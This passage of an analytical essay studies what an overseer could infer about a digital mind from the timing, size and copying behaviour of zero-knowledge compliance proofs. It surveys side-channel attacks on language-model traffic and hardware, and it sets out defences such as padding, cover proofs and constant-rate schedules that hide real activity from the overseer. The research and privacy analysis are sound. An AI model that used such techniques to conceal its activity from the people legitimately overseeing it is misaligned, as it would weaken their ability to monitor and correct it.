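An intersection attack can fail if the target is missing from a single list, for example because the relay held a proof longer than usual. A statistical disclosure attack tolerates such gaps because it counts how often each mind appears on the lists instead of eliminating any that are absent. Suppose the target appears on 60 per cent of the lists and everyone else on 50 per cent. About 760 proofs would then usually separate the target from the rest, with a 5 per cent chance that any other mind looked equally suspicious. This figure comes from the same averaging formula, with a stricter threshold because any of the 999 other minds could be a false match.

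According to Liu and colleagues' history of both attacks, Kesdogan and colleagues showed in 2002 that long observation wears down the anonymity of people with regular habits, and Danezis proposed the statistical version in 2003. The habits matter more than the size of the crowd. If one mind among 100 has a 90 per cent chance of being the sender and the other 99 share the rest equally, the overseer's remaining uncertainty is about 1.1 bits, compared with 3.3 bits for ten equally likely minds.

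Real payment networks provide some evidence that timing can link hidden activity. Biryukov and Tikhomirov linked transactions by how news of them spread from computer to computer. Tikhomirov explains in *Clustering transactions in Bitcoin and other cryptocurrencies* that the method connects to many nodes and records when each one announces a transaction. Transactions from the same source tend to spread in similar ways. Zcash nodes announce each transaction to a few random neighbours at a time, with delays in between, which hindered the analysis but did not stop it.

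The pair reported high accuracy on Bitcoin and Zcash, and estimated that a full-scale attack on Bitcoin would cost hundreds of dollars. They tested the method on their own transactions, so they could check the results, but those transactions may not have been typical. A compliance regime with several collection points would give an overseer the same kind of data. The overseer could compare how long each proof took to reach each point, even if the relay had removed the sender's name.

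*PING and REJECT* also shows how an attacker could link two payment addresses to one wallet. Zcash users can give a different address to everyone who pays them, and the addresses have no visible connection. In the REJECT attack, the attacker sent a malformed payment to each address. Only a wallet that could decrypt a payment noticed the fault, so only the payee's node returned an error. If one node rejected both payments, both addresses belonged to the same wallet. This worked even through Tor, a network that hides its users' locations, because the attacker needed only to know that both errors came over the same connection. Two pseudonyms that share a prover could have a similar weakness if a request to one slows the other's reply.

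A label that repeats from proof to proof would let the overseer link the proofs without any of this work. *HFIPay* (Wang, 2026) describes a system for sending cryptocurrency to an email address or phone number. Payments to the same person share no public tag until that person claims them, and the recipient's hidden keys change each period. A payment may show its period, but Wang recommends a shared calendar label, such as the day or week number, because a label unique to the recipient would itself be a tag. Wang does not claim that the design protects against network traffic analysis.

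In a compliance regime, the tag could be a key identifier, a rare software version or a timing habit. Tramèr's remedy for the Monero leak gives each machine a fixed timing offset, which works well when the recipient already knows the sender. If the minds are pseudonymous, however, proofs that always arrived 23 seconds past the minute would identify their machine, so every mind would need the same offset or a new random one for each proof.

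Protection also depends on whether people use it. *Alt-Coin Traceability*, a 2020 comparison of two private currencies, found Monero effectively untraceable and Zcash easier to trace, despite Zcash's strong cryptography. It attributed this to Zcash's reluctance to make changes that alter how its users behave. A regime that let minds choose when and how they submit proofs might make them easier to trace for the same reason.

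### Dividing the leak between channels

A designer would like to know how much of the total leak comes from size and how much from timing. Liu, Cheng and Liu took up this question in a second paper, *Structural Decomposability of Encrypted Traffic Side-Channel Leakage* (2026), which adds a third channel, the direction in which each packet travels. If X is the activity that the observer wants to identify, and S, D and T are the size, direction and timing of the traffic, the chain rule of information theory gives

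I(X; S, D, T) = I(X; S) + I(X; D | S) + I(X; T | S, D).

Each term counts only what a channel adds to those before it, so the three add up exactly to the total.

The researchers tried this on recordings of visits to 95 websites through Tor. Tor sends data in cells of a fixed size, so they took the contribution of size to be about zero. They then calculated how much three measures of each visit revealed about which site it was. The share of incoming packets revealed 0.637 bits, the average gap between packets added 0.018, and the frequency with which the traffic changed direction added 0.219, for a total of 0.874 bits. A defence called FRONT, which adds dummy packets, cut the information from the share of incoming packets by 63 per cent and the total by about half, while sending 41 per cent more packets. It did not reduce the information from the gap between packets.

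These three numbers capture only about an eighth of the roughly 6.6 bits needed to identify one of 95 equally likely sites. Timing may still matter a good deal, because the average gap leaves out the order and rhythm of the packets. According to the earlier paper by Liu and colleagues, other researchers combined many more features of Tor traffic and recovered nearly all the information about which of 100 sites a person had visited.

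The small timing term may not be real. The method sorts measurements into bins and counts them, which tends to give a positive result even for unrelated quantities. With 95 sites, five bins for each number and 19,000 recordings, this bias is up to about 0.07 bits for the timing term by the standard approximation, several times the reported value. The bias could also account for much of the 0.219 bits. For the first term, the bias is only about 0.014 bits, so the finding that the share of incoming packets identifies websites is secure.

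The division also depends on the order of the terms, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose that proof size and delay each reveal an episode's tier exactly. Whichever comes first is then credited with all 3.46 bits, and the other with none. A designer who padded the proofs because size seemed to cause the whole leak would find that delay still revealed the tier. The designer can avoid this mistake by measuring what each channel leaks by itself as well as what it adds to the others.

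The website results carry over poorly to compliance proofs, because most of the measured leak came from the direction of traffic, and proofs travel only from the mind to the overseer.

### Whether the leak is inevitable

In their first paper, Liu, Cheng and Liu claim to prove that encrypted traffic must leak. They consider two activities whose traffic differs, on average, by at least Δ in some statistic, such as the number of bytes sent. Padding, delay and the network then distort the traffic by an average distance of at most C. The constant L limits how much the statistic can change for each unit of distortion, and ρ is the share of the difference that the observer's equipment preserves. If the two activities are equally likely, then

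I(X; Y) ≥ (1 / (2 ln 2)) × (ρ(Δ − 2LC) / 2)², provided that C < Δ / (2L).

In the paper's example, Δ is 1, LC is 0.2 and ρ is 0.8. The observer can then identify the activity at least 62 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by guessing. At least about 0.04 bits leak.

The theorem's conclusion follows largely from its condition on C, which requires the distortion to be too small to erase the difference between the two activities, so the record must still carry some information about which one took place. The theorem doesn't cover systems with heavier padding. If a prover sends one 223-kilobyte proof every minute whatever the mind is doing, both activities leave identical records, and size and timing leak nothing.

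Liu and colleagues rule this out for a practical reason. Voice calls cannot tolerate delays much above 150 milliseconds, and forcing video and text messages into the same constant stream would make most applications useless. Some leakage is probably unavoidable in such systems. But an overseer can usually wait an hour for a compliance proof, so a compliance regime can tolerate far more delay than a telephone call can. The theorem is therefore stronger evidence that efficient traffic leaks information than that compliance proofs must leak it.

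### Noise in a running record

A regime that cannot maintain a constant stream of proofs could accept some leakage and limit it with differential privacy. This guarantees that, for any two records that differ only in one proof, anything the overseer might see is at most e^ε times as likely under one record as under the other. If ε is 0.1, that factor is about 1.1, so the overseer can hardly tell whether the proof was there.

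The guarantee weakens with each release. By the basic composition rule, if each of k releases satisfies the guarantee with ε, together they satisfy it with kε. After 100 releases at ε = 0.1, the factor could be as large as e^10, or about 22,000, which is almost no protection.

The problem of publishing statistics from a record that keeps growing is called continual observation. Suppose a trusted relay checks the proofs and gives the overseer only a running total, updated every second, with ε set to 1 for the whole series. If the relay adds fresh noise to every total, the noise has to grow in proportion to the length of the record, because a proof that arrives in the first second affects every later total. If the relay instead adds a little noise to each second's count and sums the noisy counts, each proof affects only one count, and the error grows with the square root of the record's length.

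A third method groups the seconds into blocks of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and adds noise to the count for each block. The total for the first 13 seconds is the sum of one block of 8, one of 4 and one of 1. Over 2^20 seconds, or about 12 days, each proof belongs to 21 blocks and each total is the sum of at most 20. The table compares the standard deviation of each method's error with Laplace noise, the usual choice for this guarantee.

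| Method | After 12 days | After 388 days |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh noise on every total | 1.5 million | 47 million |
| Noise on each second's count | 1,400 | 8,200 |
| Noise on blocks, at most | 130 | 180 |

The hypothetical regime would produce about 121,000 proofs in 12 days and 3.9 million in 388 days, so the block method gives a useful total but the first method does not. The block method's error still grows slowly as the record lengthens, and some growth is unavoidable under this strict form of the guarantee.

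These figures assume that only one proof needs protecting. If a mood changes the timing of 100 proofs, the bound for the mood is e^100, which is too large to be useful. To protect the mood, the relay would have to add about 100 times as much noise, and the block method's error after 12 days would rise to roughly 13,000. Protecting a trait that affects every proof would take so much noise that the total would be unusable.

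An overseer that received the proofs directly could count them exactly, so the mind would have to add noise by actually delaying proofs and sending cover proofs. Since it cannot send a negative number of proofs, it would also need to send cover proofs steadily, so that it could send fewer when the noise was negative. Similar systems exist for other traffic. Liu and colleagues mention Vuvuzela and Stadium, which protect message metadata, and NetShaper, which calculates the bandwidth and delay needed for a chosen ε.

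### Copied and restored minds

Copying a mind, or restoring it from a backup, can make the proofs themselves leak information, in addition to their timing and other metadata. The secrecy guarantee for repeated proofs assumes that the prover uses fresh random numbers each time. A complete backup includes the state of the random-number generator, so two copies may draw the same "random" numbers.

The simulator for the graph-colouring proof works by resetting the verifier's program and trying again. An overseer that could similarly reset the real prover could learn the whole colouring. It would repeatedly restore the prover to the moment after it had sealed the colours and ask about a different line each time. The colours would be shuffled the same way in every run, so the answers would fit together. For a graph with 100 points, this might take as few as 50 runs.

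Many shorter proofs fail even faster. In one common design, the prover knows a secret number w. It picks a random number r, sends a commitment to r, receives a challenge c, and replies with

s = r + cw (mod q),

where q is a public prime. One reply reveals nothing about w, because r could be anything. But if two copies use the same r and w with different challenges, the overseer can subtract one reply from the other and solve for the secret:

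w = (s₁ − s₂) / (c₁ − c₂) (mod q).

For example, let q be 101, w be 37 and r be 20. A challenge of 5 gives a reply of 3, and a challenge of 9 gives 50. The replies differ by 47 and the challenges differ by 4. Dividing 47 by 4 modulo 101 gives 37, the value of w.

This also affects non-interactive proofs. Two copies that prove exactly the same statement produce the same proof, which is harmless. But if the overseer gives each copy a different nonce, the challenges differ and the equation applies. In a STARK, the random mask is large enough to cover the points that one proof reveals, but two proofs with the same mask and different points can together reveal more than the mask covers.

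The witness can be something other than a key, such as the record of an episode. If somebody copied a mind after it recorded an episode but before it proved that episode, both copies might prove it with the same randomness. If the copies had already diverged and each used the same randomness to prove its own new episode, the overseer would get an equation linking the two secrets. The equation alone would not be enough to solve for either secret, but anyone who also knew one could calculate the other.

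Resettable zero knowledge is the stronger guarantee that survives such resets. In a standard method, the verifier first commits to all its challenges. The prover then derives its random numbers from that commitment and the statement, using a secret key and a function whose outputs look random to anyone without the key. If an overseer resets the prover and changes a challenge, the commitment changes too, and so the prover's random numbers are completely different. If the overseer changes nothing, it gets the same proof again.

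A non-interactive prover can do something similar by deriving its randomness from a secret key, the statement and the witness. But two copies of a mind could then produce identical proofs, which would show that both hold the same episode. Mixing in fresh hardware randomness would normally prevent that, and if this randomness failed or repeated, the prover would still be protected against the equation above.

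Long-term memory raises a related problem even without copying, since every episode's proof might refer to the same stored memories. The same problem arises in Song, where a company proves many responses from a language model whose weights stay the same. Opening parts of the commitment to the weights in each proof would gradually make it worse at hiding them. Song checks those openings inside the zero-knowledge proof, where the verifier never sees them, and claims to allow an unlimited number of proofs. But the paper lists the simulator for its newer prover as an open problem, so the claim is not yet settled for that version.

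Resettable proofs would not stop an overseer from linking two copies through state they share. Monero had this problem when its blockchain forked, or split into two versions. A Monero payment hides the coin it spends among decoys and includes a marker that prevents anyone from spending the same coin twice. According to Monero's *Post-Mortem of find_and_save_rings() bug* (2025), a person who spent an old coin on both sides of a fork produced the same marker twice. An observer could then compare the two groups of coins, and if they had only one coin in common, that was the real one.

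If a regime gave minds one-time markers to stop them from submitting a proof twice, two copies of a mind could expose each other. Both would use the same inherited marker, so the overseer would learn that they were copies and could compare the groups in which they were hiding.

In 2018, Monero added a database to its wallet that stores the decoys, so that a second payment with the same coin can reuse them. Copied minds could reuse decoys this way only if they stayed in contact or had chosen the decoys before the copying. The database also introduced a leak. The first time a user loaded a wallet from a file, one of the database's functions sent the identifiers of the user's outgoing payments to the node, which could belong to a stranger. The bug affected wallets from version 0.12.0.0 to 0.18.4.1, and the project fixed it only in 2025. The bug was therefore already present when *Alt-Coin Traceability*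 judged Monero effectively untraceable.

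## What an overseer could infer about a mind

No published study appears to measure what proof metadata reveals about a digital mind's mental life. The closest evidence comes from studies of language models' encrypted traffic and hardware signals, and of people's phone records, typing and reaction times. In most of these studies, the observer had far more data than one arrival time and one size per episode.

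The evidence supports some inferences much better than others, and the table lists them from easiest to hardest. A labelled example is an observation whose cause the overseer already knows, such as the proving time of an episode that the mind says it spent on arithmetic.

| What the overseer might infer | Channels | Labelled examples needed | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activity, load and daily rhythm | Arrival times, proving time, proof size, bills | Few or none | High if these are visible |
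| Kinds of task and recurring concerns | Predicates, outward actions, patterns of time and size over many episodes | None if a predicate names the subject, otherwise many of each kind | Fair for broad kinds |
| Emotional or deliberative states | Changes in length and pace from the mind's own baseline | Many episodes in which somebody knows the mind's state | Unknown, with frequent errors likely |
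| The content of thoughts | Emissions from the hardware, or an episode's length checked against a short list of guesses | Recordings from the same model and hardware | Very low from proofs alone |

### Activity, load and daily rhythm

When a proof follows every episode, the overseer can see when a mind is busy without using statistics. To estimate how much the mind is doing, the overseer has to convert time into computation. This is easy for language models, because they write text as a series of tokens (words or parts of words) and repeat much the same computation for each one. *PAGE404* (2026), which describes an attack on the isolation between programs sharing a graphics processor, reports that running time rose linearly with the number of tokens a model read and wrote. The test covered only 20 prompts on one small model, Google's Gemma 3 1B, and the attacker had identified the model and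 timed it in advance. But the result is consistent with how these models work, and a mind built on a similar model would probably behave the same way.

Power use can show what sort of work the hardware is doing. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the supply cables of one NVIDIA H200 processor and recorded 930 five-second traces from 17 language models and 25 other workloads. Their classifier distinguished training, ordinary use of a model and non-AI work with 97 per cent accuracy, even on models absent from its training data. Training runs made up 510 of the traces, so always answering "training" would have been right 55 per cent of the time. If a mind learned by updating its weights (the numbers that store what a model has learned), the same probe might show when it was learning and when it was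 only thinking. But someone has to attach the probe to the machine, which a remote overseer can't do.

Earlier attacks used the processor's own monitoring software. According to *Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference* (2026), one of them read power and temperature without special privileges and identified which family of model was running. NVIDIA responded by recommending that operators turn this monitoring off in confidential systems and in systems that split one processor between users.

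An overseer could easily see a daily rhythm but would find it harder to interpret. A mind that works for people in one country may be busiest while they are awake, and a mind that buys its own computing may think most when electricity is cheap. A week of silence could mean rest, a holiday or a broken machine.

### Kinds of task and recurring concerns

Language-model services usually send a reply while the model is still writing it. Because encryption does not hide length, a service that sends one token at a time reveals the length of every token. In 2024, Weiss and colleagues trained a language model to guess sentences from these lengths. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) reports that they reconstructed 27 per cent of responses and inferred the topic of 53 per cent.

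In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) trained detectors to recognise a single topic, the legality of money laundering, from the sizes and timing of the encrypted messages. They put each of 100 phrasings of the question to each of 28 models 100 times, and also asked each model 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora. They tested the detectors on 20 phrasings held back from training to see whether they had learned the topic and not just the wording.

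McDonald and Bar Or scored the detectors by the area under the precision-recall curve, which measures how well a detector finds its targets without raising false alarms. A perfect detector scores 100 per cent, and they put guessing at 50. In their results table, the best detector for each model scored above 98 per cent on 12 models, although their text says 17. On the most resistant model, Amazon's Nova Lite, the best detector scored 71.2 per cent. These scores predate changes that several providers, including OpenAI and Microsoft, made to their systems after McDonald and Bar Or reported the problem.

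About 46 per cent of the recordings concerned money laundering, whereas a real eavesdropper might be looking for one conversation in 10,000. McDonald and Bar Or projected their results to that ratio. For 17 models, they report that a detector strict enough to catch only 5 to 20 per cent of the target conversations would raise no false alarms.

That projection is fragile. The published percentages fit a test with about 2,340 unrelated questions, a fifth of the total, so "every alarm" seems to mean that none of them set off a false alarm. If one had, the projected share of correct alarms would have fallen from 100 per cent to about 4.5 per cent for a detector that caught a fifth of its targets. McDonald and Bar Or warn that the figures are a long extrapolation and should be read conservatively.

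Most of the signal came from message sizes. For the model Mistral Large, one detector scored 100 per cent from sizes alone and 64.3 per cent from timing alone. No detector using only timing scored above 85.4 per cent on any model. A compliance regime can make every proof the same size, which would remove the more informative channel. Each proof also has only one arrival time, while a streamed reply may have hundreds.

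Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, tested whether an observer could sort requests into six kinds: summaries, code, mathematics, logic puzzles, technical explanations and adversarial requests. They wrote ten prompts of each kind and sent every prompt 100 times to each of ten models. Using only the traffic from the replies, a classifier identified the kind of an unfamiliar prompt 67.4 per cent of the time, compared with 16.7 per cent for guessing. It most often confused code with mathematics, because the replies arrived at a similar pace.

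When the classifier could use only the total volume of each reply, its accuracy fell to 37.1 per cent. This is the paper's closest test to a regime in which the overseer learns only the length of each episode. That accuracy is more than double the rate for guessing, but the classifier was still wrong most of the time. The tests used only ten prompts of each kind, so it's hard to know how well any of these results would hold for other questions.

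A long project would produce a series of proofs, and their timing might reveal what a single proof does not. Pouryousef and colleagues studied a similar leak in the encrypted traffic between AI agents (programs that use a language model to plan and carry out tasks) and their models. Teams of two to five agents worked on ten kinds of task, such as bargaining, fixing software bugs and analysing contracts, with 15 examples of each. A classifier identified the kind of task from the traffic about 85 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent for guessing. After the researchers removed every measurement of size, it was still right 54 per cent of the time for one way of organising the team and 58.7 per cent for another. So if a mind sent a proof after every step of a project, making the proofs the same size would probably not hide the kind of project.

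The observer in these tests had the advantage of having labelled recordings of every kind of task and knowing that there were only ten kinds. A mind might do something outside all ten categories, and a classifier of this type would still give it the nearest label. The researchers also assumed that the observer could tell where each task's traffic began and ended. A compliance regime would give the overseer some of this information, since every proof covers one episode.

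Repeated tasks can reveal something about whoever keeps doing them. *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis* (2025) describes how encrypted traffic can reveal which specialised agent a person is using, and then attributes of that person. In its example, a user whose traffic shows a disease-diagnosis agent is probably a doctor. *Detecting Shadow AI* reports that the method scored 0.866 out of 1 at identifying agents, on a measure that counts both missed and false identifications. The same reasoning could mislead an overseer about a digital mind, because a mind whose traffic suggests medical questions every evening may be worried about illness or may be working for a customer who is worried.

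Repeated phone calls can reveal a lot about a person when the observer also knows who is at the other end. *MetaPhone* (Mutchler, 2014) analysed call logs from 546 volunteers, who had contacted 33,688 numbers. Public business directories identified 18 per cent of these numbers. These matches showed that 57 per cent of the volunteers had contacted a health service, 8 per cent a religious organisation and 7 per cent a gun dealer or repairer. Of the volunteers who had called a religious organisation, 15 also stated their religion, or lack of one, on Facebook. Assuming that people belonged to the religion they called most was right for 11 of them. With only 15 people, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 50 to 90 per cent. *MetaPhone* doesn't give the success rate for always guessing the most common religion.

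An earlier report from the project, Web Policy's *MetaPhone* (2013), examined whether phone records could identify volunteers' romantic partners. Among volunteers with a partner, over 60 per cent called that person most often and over 70 per cent texted them most often. The researchers found it much harder to tell whether someone had a partner at all.

*Evaluating the privacy properties of telephone metadata* (Mayer, Mutchler and Mitchell, 2016) extended this work. According to Stanford News' *Stanford computer scientists show telephone metadata can reveal surprisingly sensitive personal information* (2016), more than 800 volunteers supplied records of over 250,000 calls and 1.2 million texts. Using roughly six months of records, the researchers inferred that one person probably had an irregular heartbeat from calls to a cardiologist, a pharmacy and a hotline for a heart monitor. They called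 their dataset "small and unrepresentative" in a passage that Boing Boing (2016) quoted.

These inferences depended on knowing which numbers people called. In a compliance regime, the nearest equivalent to a phone number is an action the overseer can see, or a predicate that names a subject. If every proof covers the same rules and the episode ends without a visible action, the overseer has something more like a phone bill with all the numbers removed.

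### Emotional and deliberative states

People's typing offers some evidence that timing can reflect mood. In a 2011 field study, Clayton Epp, Michael Lippold and Regan Mandryk recorded 12 people's keystrokes and asked them how they felt. The researchers' classifiers recognised six states, including nervousness, sadness and tiredness, with 77 to 88 per cent accuracy.

Those classifiers had the volunteers' own reports to learn from and the timing of every key press. Knowing when a proof arrived is more like knowing when somebody finished a letter. Mood may also affect a digital mind's speed less directly, because a processor runs the same instruction equally fast whatever the mind is feeling, while a tired person's fingers slow down. A mood would show in the metadata only if it changed what the mind computed, for example by making it check a decision five times.

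For more than 150 years, psychologists have studied what the duration of a mental process can reveal. In the 1860s, the Dutch physiologist Franciscus Donders compared how long people took to respond to any signal with how long they took when they first had to identify it. He subtracted the first time from the second to estimate how long the identification took. This method works only if adding a mental step leaves the others unchanged, which often isn't true.

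In a 1966 experiment, Saul Sternberg asked people to memorise up to six digits, then showed them one digit and timed how long they took to say whether it was on the list. Each extra digit on the list added about 38 milliseconds, whether the answer was yes or no. Sternberg concluded that people compared the digits one at a time and went through the whole list even after finding a match. Other psychologists later showed that comparing all the digits at once, with each comparison slowing down as the list grew, could produce the same times. An observer could therefore infer from the timings how the work grew with the length of the list, but not which process people used.

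Deliberation time is especially easy to misread. Ian Krajbich and colleagues argued in 2015 that people choose slowly when they like two options about equally, so being quicker to share money than to keep it doesn't necessarily mean that generosity is instinctive and selfishness takes thought. By changing the amounts at stake, they could change which choice was faster. Similarly, an overseer might see that a mind deliberated for a long time before refusing an order and conclude that it had been scheming, when it had only found the decision close.

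The length of a trace measures computation more exactly than a reaction time measures thought, because it includes no delay from nerves or muscles. Like a reaction time, though, it doesn't reliably show how difficult a thought was. A language model does roughly the same work for every token, so a long, trivial thought takes more steps than a short, difficult one. McDonald and Bar Or describe an earlier attack by Carlini and Nasr on services that speed up their models when the text is easy to predict. The speed of such a service's reply partly reflects how predictable its words are, which is different from how hard the question was.

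Many language models write out hidden reasoning before they answer. Song's proof system for such models lets an observer see how many reasoning tokens each response used, because the provider reports that number anyway. A high count may mean that the question was hard, but it may also mean that the user asked for more effort or that the model tends to repeat itself.

The overseer's best evidence about a mind's mood would probably be a change in its habits. If a mind's evening reflections took two minutes every day for a year and then began to take ten, the overseer could reasonably conclude that something had changed. But the cause might be grief, a new hobby or a software update.

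### The content of thoughts

An episode's length reveals far too little information to reconstruct a thought. Claude Shannon estimated that English text carries roughly one bit per letter, so a 500-letter paragraph holds about 500 bits. In the invented regime, an episode's tier reveals at most 3.46 bits, enough to cut a list of equally likely guesses to about one-eleventh of its length.

The length of an episode may reveal a mind's answer if the overseer already knows the question and there are only a few possible answers, which it also knows. McDonald and Bar Or describe work by Zhang and colleagues, who estimated the number of tokens in a response from the time it took. That number could then indicate which language a model was translating into, or how it had classified something. Similarly, if an overseer asks a mind to choose between two plans, and one takes much longer to explain, the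 length of the episode may reveal the choice.

Recovering an unknown thought takes much finer signals. In *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs* (2026), researchers used electromagnetic emissions from a processor to recover tokens as a language model generated them. They trained their system on recordings with known tokens, and one version could predict tokens absent from those recordings. They also recovered some of the meaning of the user's prompt. An attacker would need measuring equipment close to the machine running the mind.

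Gargiulo and Kulp cite other attacks on models that send each token to a few specialised parts of the network, called experts. The choice of experts can reveal enough to reconstruct the user's text. A compliance proof would hide those choices along with the rest of the trace. But a designer who published a separate activity count for each part of a mind, perhaps to make bills easier to check, would disclose a summary of those choices.

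### Labelled examples from copied minds

An overseer of digital minds might be able to get much better labelled examples than a researcher who studies people, who has to recruit volunteers and trust what they report. The overseer could ask a consenting mind to share its full traces along with its proofs, or run a copy in scripted situations and record the metadata each situation produced.

Collecting the recordings would not take long. McDonald and Bar Or collected up to 21,716 from each model. In the invented regime, one copy would complete that many episodes in just over two days, and 100 copies would take about half an hour. The overseer could also put copies through the same conversation a thousand times with one detail changed, which nobody can do with a person.

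One mind's consent to publish its labelled traces could expose others. If a thousand minds share a design, one volunteer's traces may help the overseer interpret proofs from the other 999, much as one person's DNA test reveals something about relatives. Obtaining labels for moods could also require cruelty, because the overseer would need a copy that had panicked to learn how panic affects the timing of proofs.

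Labels for moods would be less certain than labels for tasks. The overseer knows whether it gave a copy a contract to analyse, but to label a mood it would have to ask the copy whether it felt anxious, or rely on a measurement of the copy's internal state. If the copy's reports are mistaken, a detector trained on them will reproduce the mistakes.

Labels may also stop working when the mind changes. When Pouryousef and colleagues trained a classifier on agent teams organised in one way and tested it on teams organised in another, its accuracy fell from 83 to 52 per cent, though the tasks and the underlying model were the same. In a separate test, their classifier learned to recognise individual models, but rewording the prompts cut its accuracy from 93.2 to 69.5 per cent. It could also tell apart two models that had started from the same network, one of which had been trained further in scientific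 reasoning. The further training had evidently changed the traffic, so an overseer's labels might become less reliable for a mind that kept learning after they were collected.

Coarse distinctions seem to survive such changes better than fine ones. Gargiulo and Kulp's 97 per cent figure came from models missing from the training data, though all of the measurements came from a single processor. An overseer could probably use labels from one mind to tell whether another of similar design was learning or idling. To recognise a particular worry, it would probably need recent labels from the same mind. A regime could limit the overseer's access to labels by forbidding it from keeping or running copies, but the overseer could still collect them from willing minds.

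### How often an alarm would be right

Suppose an overseer builds a detector for a state, such as severe distress, that is present in 1 per cent of episodes. The detector flags 95 per cent of the episodes with that state (its sensitivity) and clears 95 per cent of those without it (its specificity). Both figures are higher than most of the accuracies above.

In the invented regime, 100 of a day's 10,000 episodes would involve the state, and the detector would catch 95 of them. It would also raise false alarms for 5 per cent of the other 9,900 episodes, or 495. Only 95 of the 590 alarms, about 16 per cent, would be correct. A mind that was never in the state would still set off about 500 alarms a day.

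The next table shows how this share depends on the rarity of the state and on the specificity, with sensitivity fixed at 95 per cent.

| Share of episodes with the state | Correct alarms at 95% specificity | Correct alarms at 99.9% specificity |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 95% | 99.9% |
| 10% | 68% | 99% |
| 1% | 16% | 91% |
| 0.1% | 2% | 49% |

The results from Pouryousef and colleagues allow a similar calculation for a real classifier. When all six kinds of request were equally common, the classifier caught 71 per cent of the adversarial ones, and 66 per cent of its adversarial labels were correct. If adversarial requests made up only 1 per cent of the total, and the other five kinds shared the rest equally, about 9 per cent of those labels would be correct.

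Some detectors remain accurate when their targets are rare. Liu and colleagues cite tests at a real campus gateway in which more than 93 per cent of the alarms from a method for identifying anonymous traffic were correct, even with 1,000 other connections for every target. That requires at most about one false alarm per 13,000 other connections. Such accuracy is possible when the target leaves a distinctive mark, as in the earlier example of a crisis that always produces a proof of a unique size, but nothing suggests that moods leave one.

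Repeated alarms could help if a state lasts for several episodes. If the detector's errors were independent, two alarms in a row would be right about 78 per cent of the time and three about 99 per cent. In practice the errors may well repeat. If the way a mind does its accounts happens to resemble distress, the detector will go off every time the mind does them, and the overseer will grow more confident in the same mistake.

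In this case, the absence of an alarm is more informative than an alarm. If the detector raises no alarm, the chance that the episode involved the state falls from 1 per cent to about 0.05 per cent. An overseer could sensibly use such a detector to decide which minds not to worry about, or when to offer help that a mind is free to decline.

### A threat to privacy and a poor basis for accusation

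One can read this evidence as a warning about mental privacy. Stanford News notes that American law gave phone metadata less protection than the content of calls, partly on the assumption that nobody could infer specific sensitive facts from it. Using a few months of records and simple methods, Mayer and colleagues found that this assumption was wrong. An overseer with years of proofs, better classifiers and copies of the mind could infer more. Even crude inferences could do harm, since a mind that knew the overseer recorded how long its thoughts were might avoid long ones.

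One can also read Mutchler's report as a warning about false accusation. It describes a volunteer who contacted a home improvement store, locksmiths, a hydroponics dealer and a head shop (which sells equipment for smoking cannabis) within three weeks. The obvious guess about what that person was doing could easily be wrong. The report gives five such patterns. The researchers corroborated two of them from public sources, but chose not to ask the other three people because the subjects were so sensitive. The report therefore gives no way to tell whether those three inferences are correct.

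*Machine Learning Against Terrorism* argues that machine learning has inherent performance limits when used for mass surveillance, and that the usual defence of collecting "only metadata" is at least partly flawed.

A weak detector can threaten a digital mind's privacy. The zero-knowledge proof hides the facts that would show an alarm to be false, so the easiest way to check an alarm is to open the trace. The mind could offer a further proof instead, but nobody knows how to write "was not distressed" as a predicate. If the overseer opened every trace that set off the detector in the example, it would read 495 episodes a day in which nothing was wrong to find 95 real problems.

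## What padding costs

The strongest defence against these inferences is a constant-rate schedule, which sends one fixed-size proof at regular intervals, whatever the mind is doing. When the mind has nothing to prove, it sends a cover proof, which is a valid proof about dummy computation.

### One proof at every tick

Suppose the clock ticks once a second. Before the regime begins, the two sides publish the time between ticks, the list of rules, the proof size and the maximum episode length. A minute before each tick, the prover takes the oldest unproven episode from a queue, or runs a dummy computation if the queue is empty. It pads the trace to the maximum length, proves compliance with every rule on the list and wraps the proof to the published size. A separate program then sends the proof exactly on the tick.

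The overseer also needs to know that the mind hasn't hidden an episode by sending a cover proof in its place. Linking the proofs can prevent this. Each proof would show that the mind's committed state either advanced by one episode that obeyed the rules or stayed the same. The prover would commit to the state again with fresh random numbers at every tick, so the overseer couldn't tell which had happened. FlashProve-Next, Song's system for proving language-model responses, links the turns of a conversation with a similar chain of commitments. No such chain can show that the mind isn't also running on another machine, so somebody would still have to inspect the hardware.

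If several assumptions hold, anyone with the published rules and a calendar could produce a file that looks just like the overseer's. The overseer then learns that every episode obeyed the rules and that there was at most one per tick, but not which ticks had real episodes.

| Assumption | What the overseer could notice if it fails |
|---|---|
| Every episode fits within the greatest length | A missing proof after a long episode |
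| The prover never fails because of what the mind was thinking | Missing proofs for unusual episodes |
| A busy prover doesn't slow down the sending program | Slight delays during active periods |
| Cover proofs use the same program, rules and format as real ones | Which ticks were idle |
| The clock never changes speed in response to the mind | Busy and quiet periods |
| The overseer can't measure the prover's work, or that work is constant | When the machine is working hard |

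The schedule doesn't hide outward actions, such as sending a message or paying a bill.

### The price on the running example

One proof a second makes 86,400 a day. The invented regime has 10,000 episodes a day, so the other 76,400 are cover proofs. If cover proofs are as long as real ones on average, they raise the total work about 8.6-fold. Padding every trace to 2^30 steps multiplies the work by another 5.5, so the full schedule takes about 48 times as much work as proving only the real episodes, unpadded.

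Most of that work protects only against an overseer who can measure the prover's activity. If the overseer is remote and sees only wrapped proofs, real episodes need no padding and cover proofs could use the shortest trace, 2^20 steps. The cover proofs would then add only about 4 per cent to the work, plus the wrapping.

Even when the overseer can measure the hardware, the regime could avoid most of the 48-fold increase by splitting long episodes. If every proof covered exactly 2^25 steps (about 34 million), an episode of 2^30 steps would take 32 ticks, and any episode of 2^25 steps or fewer would take one. Episodes would average 6.2 ticks, so one proof a second would still be enough. The prover would process about 2.9 trillion steps a day, only 1.5 times the unpadded total.

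Splitting episodes would require the prover to carry each rule's progress from one part to the next inside the sealed state. Short episodes would also wait behind long ones. If episodes ended at random moments but at a steady average rate, each would wait about 26 seconds on average before its first part could go out.

### Fewer ticks and longer queues

A regime that keeps one proof per episode can reduce the work by spacing the ticks further apart and letting episodes queue. If episodes again end at random moments, the average wait for a tick is

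W = s / (2(1 − ρ)),

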